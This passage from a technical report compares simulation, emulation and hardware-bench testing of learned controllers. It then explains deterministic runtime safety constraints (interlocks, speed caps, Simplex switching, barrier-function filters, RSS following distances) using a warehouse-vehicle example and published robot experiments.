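EmbedGym can also miss faults at start-up, because its tests begin when the application starts and the emulator clears the earlier log. On one of the microcontrollers, the application starts 0.4 to 0.5 s after power-on. If the warehouse vehicle's controller restarted while the vehicle was moving, the vehicle could roll 1.5 m in half a second unless the brakes engaged automatically. Engineers would have to test for that on a bench by interrupting the power.

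### Do simulated faults happen on real machines?

A drone combines an autopilot, mission software and a human pilot who can take over by remote control, and many of its faults come from how these interact. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in a search-and-rescue drone system. Their tool, SaFUZZ, generated 11,160 simulated flights and injected a command or a disturbance at a chosen moment in each.

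The researchers reduced 77 failed flights to 11 distinct cases. Three were mistakes in their own pass criteria, one was a fault in the autopilot, and the other seven were faults in how the system switched between modes. For example, the drone ignored the pilot's request for manual control if it came early in the take-off. In follow-up simulations, these requests always failed within the first second and always worked after more than five seconds. The development team had found only one of the seven faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The real flights had missed the other six because nobody had sent the wrong command at a moment that would trigger them.

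The researchers then tried six of the faults on a physical drone, and four recurred. In one of those flights the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash.

The two faults that did not recur both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers an automatic failsafe response, such as flying home, when the drone crosses it. After crossing the boundary, the drone handed over to the pilot in the field but not in simulation. Chambers and colleagues attribute this difference to poor simulation of the geofence and its failsafe behaviour. They also noticed that the real geofence behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected. The simulation was therefore least reliable for the geofence, a fixed safety limit meant to contain faults elsewhere.

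Both errors were false alarms, which take up engineers' time but do not endanger anyone. The same poor model could also hide a real fault, but the team could not tell from these flights whether it did, because they flew only scenarios that had already failed in simulation. They also left out two confirmed faults, one because it required GPS interference that they could not control outdoors and the other because it risked a crash on landing. A bench suits both cases because engineers can feed the real controller a corrupted GPS signal and only a simulated drone can crash.

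To find failures that don't appear in simulation, testers have to run the same scenarios in simulation and on real hardware, whatever the simulated result. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small indoor car in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested one driving system that uses a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, and another that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path around them. Each system drove in full simulation, in the real world and in two hybrid set-ups. In one hybrid, a real car received simulated sensor data. In the other, simulated objects were added to the real car's own sensor data. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

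| Driving system and course | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, real data with added objects | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For the same camera network, the simulation produced failures on one course that did not happen in reality and missed real failures on another. On an easier course in the first room, both systems passed every run in all four set-ups, so a team that tested only there would have concluded that the simulation was accurate.

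To find the cause of the hidden failures, the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. It then completed all eight simulated runs and all eight real ones. The fault was therefore in perception, and the simulated sensor data had been too clean to trigger it. The simulated car also travelled 0.87 m too far in a test where the real car covered 2.87 m, and its braking distance was about 2 cm shorter than the real car's 18 cm. These differences in movement affected the outcome less than the sensor data did.

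The set-up with a real car and simulated sensor data reproduced every false failure of the camera network. For the depth-sensor system, it produced half as many failures as occurred in reality, some of them in the wrong place. A test bench that injects rendered images has the same weakness, even with a real controller.

All four set-ups in the study ran the driving software on the same workstation, so the results show what real sensors and wheels add, but not what a real on-board processor would add. Each group had only eight runs, so a split of none against four would occur by chance about once in 13 comparisons. The exact failure rates would not apply to full-size vehicles, but the finding that a simulator can err in both directions probably would.

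Physical runs are slow, and comparing simulators is a faster way to spot suspicious results. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran lane-keeping software in three simulators. On one 70 m road with three bends, the car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures with a single simulator, 47% of those found also held in the others. Searching with two simulators at once raised this to 70%. A failure that appears in only one simulator may well be a quirk of that program, but simulators that agree may all omit the same thing, such as dust on a lens.

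Research on simulation accuracy often doesn't establish whether simulated tests pass and fail the right software, which is what a release manager cares about. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study can therefore establish only that simulated images look realistic.

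### Moving a neural network to another processor

Engineers usually train a neural network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the smaller computer in the machine, which may change how it behaves. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies that develop or test automated driving. A senior engineer in Britain told them that networks built with PyTorch, a common development tool, may behave differently after they are converted, optimised and installed in a vehicle, where delay and memory become important. This is one person's experience, reported without measurements.

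Conversion often stores a network's numbers with fewer digits to save time and memory. Suppose a network reports an obstacle when its confidence exceeds 0.5, and it gives a dark pallet a confidence of 0.5001. In the 16-bit format that many on-board computers use, neighbouring numbers in this range are about 0.0005 apart. The nearest one to 0.5001 is 0.5, so the network no longer reports the pallet. Rounding inside the network can also raise or lower a score. An 8-bit format is even coarser. It would store distances from 0 to 10 m in steps of about 4 cm, a fifth of the warehouse vehicle's 0.2 m margin.

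Few objects are so close to the threshold, so the converted network's average accuracy may hardly change. Those few already had low confidence scores in the original network, such as dark pallets in poor light. Comparing only average scores would hide the loss. A better check is to run both versions on the same recorded images and list every object that only one of them detects. This requires the converted network and preferably the real processor, but no plant model.

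Timing also changes on real hardware. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software package from the National Research Council Canada for developing drones that navigate with cameras and laser scanners. In simulation, its object-detection network runs on a desktop graphics processor. On the drone, it runs on a Jetson, a compact Nvidia computer, with different supporting software and weights rounded to 16 bits. The researchers report that the Jetson processes over 50 images per second, but they do not compare its detections with the desktop version's.

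The drone's camera takes 60 images per second. If the network processed 50 and the software queued the rest, then after one second it would be working on an image 0.17 s old, and the delay would keep growing. The delay from the first second alone would use up the 0.167 s that the warehouse vehicle has to react. Software that discards surplus images avoids the problem. The package's simulation could not show whether a program queues or discards images, because by default its simulated camera delivers only 8 images per second, each with far fewer pixels. A bench would show this if it sent images to the real computer at the real rate.

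Heat can slow the same computer further, because processors reduce their speed when they get too hot. Panerati and colleagues recommend testing with the real Jetson partly for this reason. A short test that starts with a cool processor can miss the slowdown, so the test has to run until the temperature settles, preferably with the computer inside the machine's closed housing.

Interviewees in Song and colleagues' study described shrinking their networks to fit the vehicle and then repeating the simulation tests. Repeating the tests helps only if the simulation uses the shrunken network, because the original will never drive the vehicle.

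### Can simulation replace the bench?

Panerati and colleagues also argue that simulation has "partially diminished" the role of bench tests for the flight controller, which keeps a drone stable. They reason that the exact firmware can now run against a simulated drone with synchronised clocks, so a bench test with the physical controller repeats much of what the simulation has already covered. They consider real hardware more important for the computer that runs the neural networks, because desktop computers differ from the Jetson in speed, memory and cooling, and for the radio links between drones, because interference and lost packets are hard to simulate.

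Good evidence supports this view when the fault is in the program's logic. Four of the six SaFUZZ drone faults tested outdoors recurred, and tests on physical boards confirmed 59 of EmbedGym's 60 verdicts. Simulation also allows many more tests in the same time. The 11,160 drone flights took 248 hours on one computer. At the 12 minutes per run that Yuan and Kurdahi allow for their bench, the same number of runs would take 93 days without a break. Most of the mode-change faults depended on a rare combination of command and timing, and a few hundred bench runs could easily have missed them.

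The phrase "exact firmware" is an overstatement, however. The package compiles the autopilot software separately for desktop processors to build the simulation. The source code may be the same, but the compiled program is not the one the drone will carry, and the parts that communicate with the physical sensors differ. The simulation would therefore miss a fault that the compiler introduces for the drone's chip. EmbedGym avoids this gap because it runs the compiled file itself. Panerati and colleagues measured how fast their simulation runs (roughly 20 times real time in total for two copies running side by side with one drone each), but not how many more faults a hardware bench would have revealed. Measuring that would require testing a set of known controller faults both in the simulation and on a bench.

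The next table sets out which kind of test can expose which fault, judging from these experiments and from what each set-up contains.

| Fault | Desktop simulation | Emulated chip | Bench with the real controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold, timeout or change of mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, but in fewer runs |
| Wrong pin or control bit | Rarely | Yes, if the emulator models the component | Yes, if the test changes the input |
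| Fault added by the compiler | No | Yes | Yes |
| Processor too slow, overloaded or too hot | No | No | Yes, in a long enough run |
| Output changed by converting a network | Only with the converted network | Only with the converted network | Yes |
| Radio interference or lost packets | Poorly | Poorly | Yes, with the real radios |
| Part that deviates from its datasheet | No | No | Only for the parts on the bench |
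| Misreading of a real scene | Unreliably | Unreliably | Unreliably, if the images are simulated |

Industry practice follows a similar division. Nearly all of Song and colleagues' interviewees use a mixture of simulation, bench and vehicle tests. Two of them want to move as much testing as possible into simulation because physical tests are expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous. One of them added that simulation may be enough for some functions but cannot expose hardware failures or delays. Seven of the nine interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers, so the sample may not be typical of the industry.

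Hardware tests also reveal faults that nobody can explain. A tester at a Chinese car maker described critical failures that appear occasionally and do not recur under the same conditions, even when the testing team, the system's owners and the suppliers investigate. The interviewees had no general solution. A simulator that gives the same result every time makes a fault easier to study, but it will not produce a fault that depends on a loose connector. A release manager who sees one unexplained failure in 500 bench runs therefore has to decide whether the bench or the software caused it, and repeating the run until it passes will not show which.

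For the warehouse fleet, the choice of test should depend on what the AI agent has changed. If it has rewritten the rule for when a vehicle returns to its charger, several thousand simulated runs will probably find more faults than a day on the bench. The safety of the perception update, however, depends on how quickly a converted network runs on the vehicle's own computer and on what it detects through a real camera. The bench can measure the speed, but checking the detections requires images of real pallets, including dark ones, recorded in the warehouse's own light.

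## How do deterministic safety constraints work?

In the bench test, the AI agent's update took 0.2 s to react, which is too slow for a warehouse vehicle travelling at 3 m/s. Even without that test, a speed limit could have prevented the collision if engineers had set it to allow for slow software. Deterministic constraints range from simple limits like this one, which take a few lines of code, to rules that check a whole route. The more complex rules cover situations that a single limit cannot, but engineers need to know more about the machine to rely on them.

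### Interlocks and range limits

An interlock prevents two conditions from holding at once. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift, which cannot move while its doors are open and cannot open its doors while it is moving. On the warehouse vehicle, an interlock could cut power to the drive motor whenever the loading flap is open, so that the vehicle stays where it is whatever speed the AI commands.

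A range limit, which engineers also call clamping, replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. For a speed command u that must lie between 0 and 2 m/s, the rule is:

permitted command = max(0, min(2, u))

A command of 3 m/s becomes 2 m/s, and a command of 1.5 m/s passes unchanged.

These rules need little information while the machine is running. The interlock depends on the flap switch and the relay that cuts the power. If the switch sticks in the closed position, the vehicle can drive with its flap open. The range limit doesn't depend on a sensor, but someone had to work out beforehand that 2 m/s is slow enough, and that calculation depends on how well the vehicle brakes.

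Blocking a command must also be safe. Cutting the power stops a vehicle on a level floor, but a vehicle on a ramp may roll, and a drone would fall. Some safety systems therefore have interlocks of their own. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe the system's requirements, which forbid this manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever a subsystem that supports it has failed.

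A machine can obey a safety rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still obeys the rule "do not touch the wall", but it cannot stop in time. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules.

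### A speed cap for the warehouse vehicle

The warehouse vehicle is in its safe set if its stopping distance fits into the clear distance ahead. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the highest speed at which this is true:

v = a × (√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

D is now the clear distance, and t and a are as before. With D = 2.0 m, t = 0.2 s and a = 3 m/s², the square root is 1.172, and the cap is 3 × 0.972, or about 2.9 m/s. At that speed the vehicle travels 0.58 m before the brakes act and 1.40 m while braking, for a total of 1.98 m. The vehicle detects obstacles only from 2.0 m away, so it can never count on more clear distance than that. The cap therefore always applies, and it lowers the vehicle's top speed by 0.1 m/s.

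The speed cap works regardless of what slows the software, such as a larger neural network, a hot processor or a crowded aisle, but only up to the delay the engineers allowed for. If they had entered the old version's 0.1 s, the cap would have been 3.2 m/s, and the vehicle could have stayed within it and still hit the pallet. They can enforce the 0.2 s limit with a timer that triggers the brakes if the software has not processed a camera image in time. The timer has to run out slightly before 0.2 s because the brakes take a moment to act.

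| Clear distance | Reaction time | Braking | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.1 s | 3 m/s² | 3.18 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 0.2 s | 3 m/s² | 2.92 m/s |
| 1.7 m | 0.2 s | 3 m/s² | 2.65 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.2 s | 3 m/s² | 1.92 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | 2.46 m/s |

A simpler version uses a few fixed steps. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) defines three zones around a small rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. The software caps the speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is in the outer zone and at 1 m/s when it is in the middle one. It stops the rover when an obstacle is in the inner zone, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The researchers set these values by experiment rather than from a formula because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

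### Simplex: switching to a backup controller

A speed cap does not help when the AI steers into a shelf or stops sending commands. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor handles such cases by switching control from the untrusted main controller to a backup controller. The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so the main controller can be a neural network or a person.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. In each control cycle it goes through these steps:

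1. It predicts the machine's state one cycle later if the main controller's command goes through.
2. It checks whether the backup could keep the machine safe from that predicted state.
3. If so, it passes the command. If not, it hands control to the backup now.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can recover, every command the monitor passes leads to another such state. So when the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over from a state it can handle.

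Suppose the warehouse vehicle is travelling at 2.8 m/s with 2.0 m clear ahead, and the monitor runs every 0.1 s. The vehicle needs 1.87 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 13 cm. After one more cycle at the same speed, only 1.72 m would be clear, 15 cm less than the vehicle needs. The monitor must therefore brake now. A monitor that checked only the present state would allow the command, and by the next check the vehicle could no longer stop in time.

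Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to judge whether the backup can recover. In the explicit approach, engineers calculate the set of safe states in advance, and the monitor looks up whether a state belongs to it. The lookup is fast, but the calculation quickly becomes too large for complicated machines. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that one standard method divides the states into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion.

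In the implicit approach, used by Auto GCAS, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre during operation and checks whether it ends somewhere safe. This approach handles changing surroundings better because the monitor can include a new obstacle in the next simulation. But prediction errors grow as the simulation looks further ahead.

The safe state depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane has to keep flying and so may circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays away from other objects. Engineers need to identify such a state and show that the backup can reach it.

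The backup can sometimes be an untested program, as long as the monitor checks every recovery path the program proposes before accepting it. If the program fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues cite work that uses a neural network as the backup in this way. Safety then depends on the check and on the machine's ability to follow the stored path.

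### Safety filters: the nearest safe command

Simplex either passes a command or discards it. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can. It needs a function h(x), where x is the machine's state and h(x) ≥ 0 marks the safe states. For the warehouse vehicle, this can be the margin from the bench test, recalculated continuously with the clear distance D at that moment:

h(x) = D − (vt + v²/(2a))

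Among the commands that the machine can carry out, the filter chooses the one nearest to the AI's command that satisfies:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number, measured per second, that the engineers choose. Control engineers call h a control barrier function. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero, so it cannot become negative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) explains that some earlier conditions were too restrictive because they did not allow h to fall even deep inside the safe set. A warehouse vehicle under such a condition could never drive up to a pallet to collect it.

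The condition becomes a limit on acceleration. At speed v, the clear distance shrinks by v metres per second. An acceleration u also lengthens the stopping distance, at a rate of u × (t + v/a). Putting both into the condition gives:

u ≤ (αh − v) / (t + v/a)

For example, a vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s when a pallet comes into view 2.0 m ahead. With the same reaction time and braking as before, its stopping distance is 1.07 m, so h is 0.93 m. The AI outputs a request to keep the speed constant.

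| α | Highest permitted acceleration | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | −1.23 m/s² | Brakes moderately |
| 2 per second | −0.15 m/s² | Brakes very gently |
| 4 per second | +2.00 m/s² | Leaves the command alone |

A smaller α therefore makes the corrections earlier and gentler. The Simplex monitor with a 0.1 s cycle would wait another 0.4 s and then brake at the full 3 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues compared both methods on a simulated car accelerating towards a wall. Both kept the car within much the same range of states, though the filters were slightly more cautious because of α.

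The filter works only if a permissible command always exists. The vehicle always has one, because full braking satisfies the condition. With several constraints, there may be no permissible command, for example if a pallet ahead requires braking while another vehicle is too close behind. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) also points out that for some machines the calculation is hard to finish within a guaranteed time. The system then still needs a backup controller for the cycles in which the filter finds no answer.

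Hobbs and colleagues say that filters avoid chatter, the rapid back-and-forth that hard switching can cause, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the drawbacks of filters. They probably have different conditions in mind. When the machine's state is known exactly, the filter's correction grows smoothly as the machine approaches the boundary, but a noisy distance sensor makes the estimated margin jump, which makes the command jump too.

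The safety filter also needs a bound on disturbances. The vehicle in the example stops 0.87 s after it detects an object, which leaves 93 cm if the object is a stationary pallet. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1 m/s covers 87 cm in that time, leaving only about 7 cm. A robust filter requires the condition to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size, such as any walking speed up to 1.5 m/s. Without this requirement, the guarantee is weaker. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set, which may include states with a slightly negative margin.

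### Rules on behaviour and whole plans

In traffic, safety also depends on what other drivers do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. They argue that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from driving into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes one. Its best-known rule is a minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

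d = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2 b_r) − v_f²/(2 b_f)}

The symbols are:

- d: the minimum safe gap between the two vehicles
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front vehicles
- ρ: the rear vehicle's response time
- a_acc: the greatest acceleration of the rear vehicle during that time
- b_r: the braking that the rear vehicle will at least apply afterwards
- b_f: the hardest braking that it expects from the front vehicle

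The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it brakes, assuming it is still speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the front vehicle's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because that vehicle keeps moving while it brakes. If the front vehicle is stationary and the rear one does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance vt + v²/(2a), the basis of the speed cap.

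Suppose two warehouse vehicles follow each other at 2.5 m/s. The rear one responds in 0.2 s, accelerating at up to 1 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 3 m/s². The calculation is based on the front one braking at no more than 4 m/s². The rear vehicle needs 1.74 m to stop and the front one 0.78 m, so the minimum gap is about 0.95 m. If the front vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is 26 cm shorter, and the rear one can hit it.

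When the gap becomes too small, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear vehicle may do anything within its acceleration limit during the response time, then must brake at a rate of at least b_r until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_f and doesn't reverse.

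When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates the acceleration the rule permits for each one separately and uses the strictest result. This is only possible because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could require the car to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The choice of b_f is partly political. A very high value covers nearly every driver, but in the extreme case the car has to treat all moving traffic ahead as stationary. In the warehouse example, that assumption would increase the gap from 0.95 m to 1.74 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

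Other rules apply to a whole task. A vehicle can keep its distance from everything and still take a route through a closed aisle or run out of battery before it reaches the charger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts several steps ahead for each command. It checks distances and road margins, and whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within its remaining fuel or time budget. If any predicted step fails a check, a fallback action replaces the command. The route and budget checks depend on an accurate map and a realistic estimate of the remaining energy, neither of which a braking rule needs.

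### What each guarantee assumes

All four mechanisms depend on the same kinds of knowledge, though in different amounts.

| | Interlock or range limit | Simplex | Safety filter | RSS following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Only for choosing the limit | How the machine moves under the main and backup controllers | How each command changes h | Acceleration and braking of both vehicles |
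| Disturbance bound | Allowed for in the limit | Worst case until recovery is complete | Worst case at every moment | Hardest braking by the front vehicle |
| State estimate | The one reading that the rule uses, if any | Position, speed and anything else that affects recovery | Every quantity in h | Both speeds and the gap |
| Timing | The relay or limiter acts in time | The switch comes before the last chance to recover | A new command is ready in every cycle | Braking starts within ρ |
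| Reachable safe state | Blocking the command is harmless | The backup can reach one | A permissible command always exists | The rear vehicle can stop |

A whole-plan rule needs everything its checks need, plus the map and the energy estimate. *Physical AI* adds the condition that the machine must be in a safe state when the protection starts. If someone switches on the speed cap when the vehicle is already travelling at 3 m/s and is 1 m from a pallet, no rule can prevent the collision.

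The survey also warns that a proof for continuous time does not automatically apply to software that acts in steps or after a delay. The filter formula for the warehouse vehicle has this weakness because it assumes that the new acceleration takes effect immediately. The term vt in h provides a sensible safety margin, but a proof would have to include the delay itself.

Jäger and colleagues showed that a safety monitor proven to work on a simplified model can fail on a real robot. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. A monitor that predicted the robot's motion 0.05 s ahead kept it within that limit in all 4,000 simulated runs, which used the same equations as the proof. With the same monitor, the real robot strayed more than 5 m, and only a prediction 0.75 s ahead kept it within the limit at every setting. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay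 before the motors respond. The researchers found the longer prediction time by trial, so the original proof does not cover it.

Software can check some of these assumptions during operation. *Physical AI* recommends monitoring the age of sensor data, the uncertainty of the state estimate, the difference between predicted and actual movement, and whether the machine can carry out the corrective command. The warehouse vehicle could compare its deceleration in each routine stop with the value its braking rule assumes, and lower its speed cap if the deceleration falls short. Gentle stops would reveal little, because a floor that allows braking at 1 m/s² may be too slippery for braking at 3 m/s². The survey also cautions that small errors do not prove a model valid.

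### How much margin is too much?

Engineers can cover almost any uncertainty by enlarging the safety margin, but the machine then does less work. If the warehouse sets the speed cap for a wet floor, where the machine brakes at 2 m/s², the cap falls from 2.9 to about 2.5 m/s. Every 100 m then takes about 6 s longer, even on the many days when the floor is dry.

A weak backup also lowers the speed cap. If the vehicle carries loads that tip over easily, its backup may brake at only 1.5 m/s², which reduces the cap to about 2.2 m/s. A better switching rule can't make up for a weak backup. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods and concludes that all of them become more restrictive when the backup is poor or the model is inaccurate.

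Uncertainty about the state can make a safety filter restrict the controller even more. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) enlarges the unsafe set to allow for errors in the estimated position. In one simulated pursuit, the resulting filter intervened in 91 to 100% of cases. Such a filter may be justified for a short emergency, but a vehicle that it corrected throughout a shift would gain little from its AI controller.

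Frequent interventions also reduce safety if they lead people to disable the system. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To define a needless intervention, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers then treated an automatic recovery as acceptable if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying.

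Lift doors need the opposite balance. A door that reopens for no reason is a minor annoyance, and passengers can take the stairs, but a door that fails to detect a person can injure them. The warehouse vehicle falls in between. Nesti and colleagues faced the same choice with their rover and kept its side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide.

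Better information can reduce the conflict. Jäger and colleagues calculate the recoverable states separately for different path curvatures, and the monitor uses only the results for the stretch ahead, so it does not have to treat every stretch as the sharpest bend. They also give the robot two backups, and the monitor accepts a command if either could recover from it. In the warehouse, a map of wet areas would let the vehicle apply the lower cap only in those areas, but it would then depend on the map being up to date.

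### Giving control back

Switching to the backup is urgent, but returning to the main controller is not, so the two decisions need different thresholds. With a single threshold, the warehouse vehicle would brake when its margin reached zero, regain a centimetre of margin, return control to the AI, accelerate and brake again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment. It can also be dangerous, because repeated switching can make a machine unstable even if it is stable under either controller alone.

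The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means the system must be in a clearly better state to switch back than it was when the backup took over. Nesti and colleagues applied it to a pendulum that a neural network balances upright. Their index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup is known to recover. The backup takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Similarly, the warehouse vehicle could wait to return control until its margin has exceeded 0.5 m for two seconds.

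That rule prevents chatter, but it does not show that the AI controller is working again. If its perception software still reacts slowly, the next pallet will cause another emergency stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched systems, which keep the backup in control until they meet a separate release condition, such as a computer restart under human supervision. The rover's inner zone is latched, since a person has to acknowledge the stop. The warehouse might sensibly allow automatic return after one intervention but require a human check after the third in an hour. These thresholds would need testing, because too many latched stops would block the aisles.

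### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof shows that a rule is safe in a model. The machine runs the rule as code on a processor, using sensor data, and the code, processor and data each need their own evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish nominal safety, which means that the car makes safe decisions if its hardware and software work correctly, from functional safety, which concerns whether they work correctly. Their RSS model addresses only nominal safety.

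The proof of a safety rule depends on how it divides the problem into cases. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies parts of RSS, treats cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other separately. It assumes that a car comes to a full stop before changing gear to move from one case to the other. A vehicle that could change direction without stopping would need a further proof.

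The code may also differ from the rule. Nesti and colleagues explain that their pendulum's guarantee requires the monitor to predict the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the omission never caused a problem in their experiments. They may well be right that the prediction was unnecessary, but the evidence comes from tests rather than from the proof. Ordinary programming errors can also make the code differ from the rule. If a distance sensor reports 1,500 mm and the code treats the number as centimetres, a pallet 1.5 m away appears to be 15 m away, and a correct formula permits full speed.

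The check must finish in time on the processor. In Jäger and colleagues' robot, the monitor took 0.028 ms on average, but its slowest cycle in about 82,000 took 4.13 ms, almost 150 times as long. Both figures are far below the 50 ms available, but they are only measurements, and the researchers say that the longest possible time needs further analysis. *Physical AI* points out that a failure of shared memory, power or scheduling can disable the main controller and its safeguard together. Nesti and colleagues reduce this risk by running the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of the same computer, although a power failure would still stop both.

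The sensors are the hardest part for the warehouse vehicle because the braking rule relies on distances from the perception software, which the AI agent in the example rewrote. The rule uses those distances even when they are wrong. By contrast, an agent could rewrite the route planner every week without affecting the proof behind the speed cap. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage of runtime assurance, since engineers can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

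Nesti and colleagues avoid this dependence on their rover. Its safety functions use only distances from a laser scanner and process them without a neural network. Only the main controller uses the camera. The warehouse could do the same with a separate distance sensor that the agent's update cannot change. Someone would still have to measure how far away that sensor detects a dark pallet, because dark surfaces reflect less of its light.

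## What have fixed constraints caught when they guarded learned components?

In published experiments, fixed constraints have kept learned controllers from hitting walls and stationary obstacles and blocked outdated commands. Most of these experiments used small robots or simulators, with faults the researchers chose. The longest record in everyday service comes from fighter aircraft, where the constraint protects human pilots.

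### A rover and a delivery robot

Nesti and colleagues put their rover's speed zones, which rely on a laser scanner, through three tests:

- They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s and sent the rover towards a wall. The zones slowed it down and stopped it before it hit the wall.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor ordered a stop within one scanner cycle, which lasts 0.1 s.
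- They doubled the network's speed commands, as an attacker might, so that it could request up to 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor and came closer to the walls, where the zones reduced its speed. It reached the end without an emergency stop.

In ordinary driving the speed caps have no effect, because the network never commands more than 1 m/s, which is also the strictest cap. Only the emergency stop could interfere, and the researchers recorded no needless stops and no missed obstacles. They do not say how many runs this covers, and they did not drive the course with the zones switched off. An unguarded rover heading for a wall at 3 m/s would have crashed, but the tests do not show how often the zones would prevent a collision in normal use.

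Their other machine, the pendulum, leaves the controller much less time to react. When someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it further from balance. The monitor then switched to the backup controller, which steadied the pendulum and returned control to the network. The monitor also switches when the network's output is late. This second trigger may well be needed, because the slowest of 10,000 measured outputs took 3.98 ms and the control cycle lasts 4 ms.

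Jäger and colleagues give counts for their delivery robot, which must stay within 1 m of its path. In simulation, they reversed the main controller's turning commands for three seconds so the robot steered away from the path. In physical tests, the robot drove in circles while they injected five to ten faults at random in each set-up. The table gives their total results across three circle sizes and three backup controllers.

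| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Interventions | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

All three violations at 0.5 s happened when the monitor could choose between two backups. The researchers attribute them to the robot switching to the faster backup mid-recovery. With either backup alone, the robot stayed within the limit. The second backup was meant to give the main controller more freedom, and in simulation it did. The monitor let the robot drift an average of 0.44 m from the path before taking over, compared with about 0.40 m with one backup, which is a small gain for a feature that used up the safety margin on the real robot.

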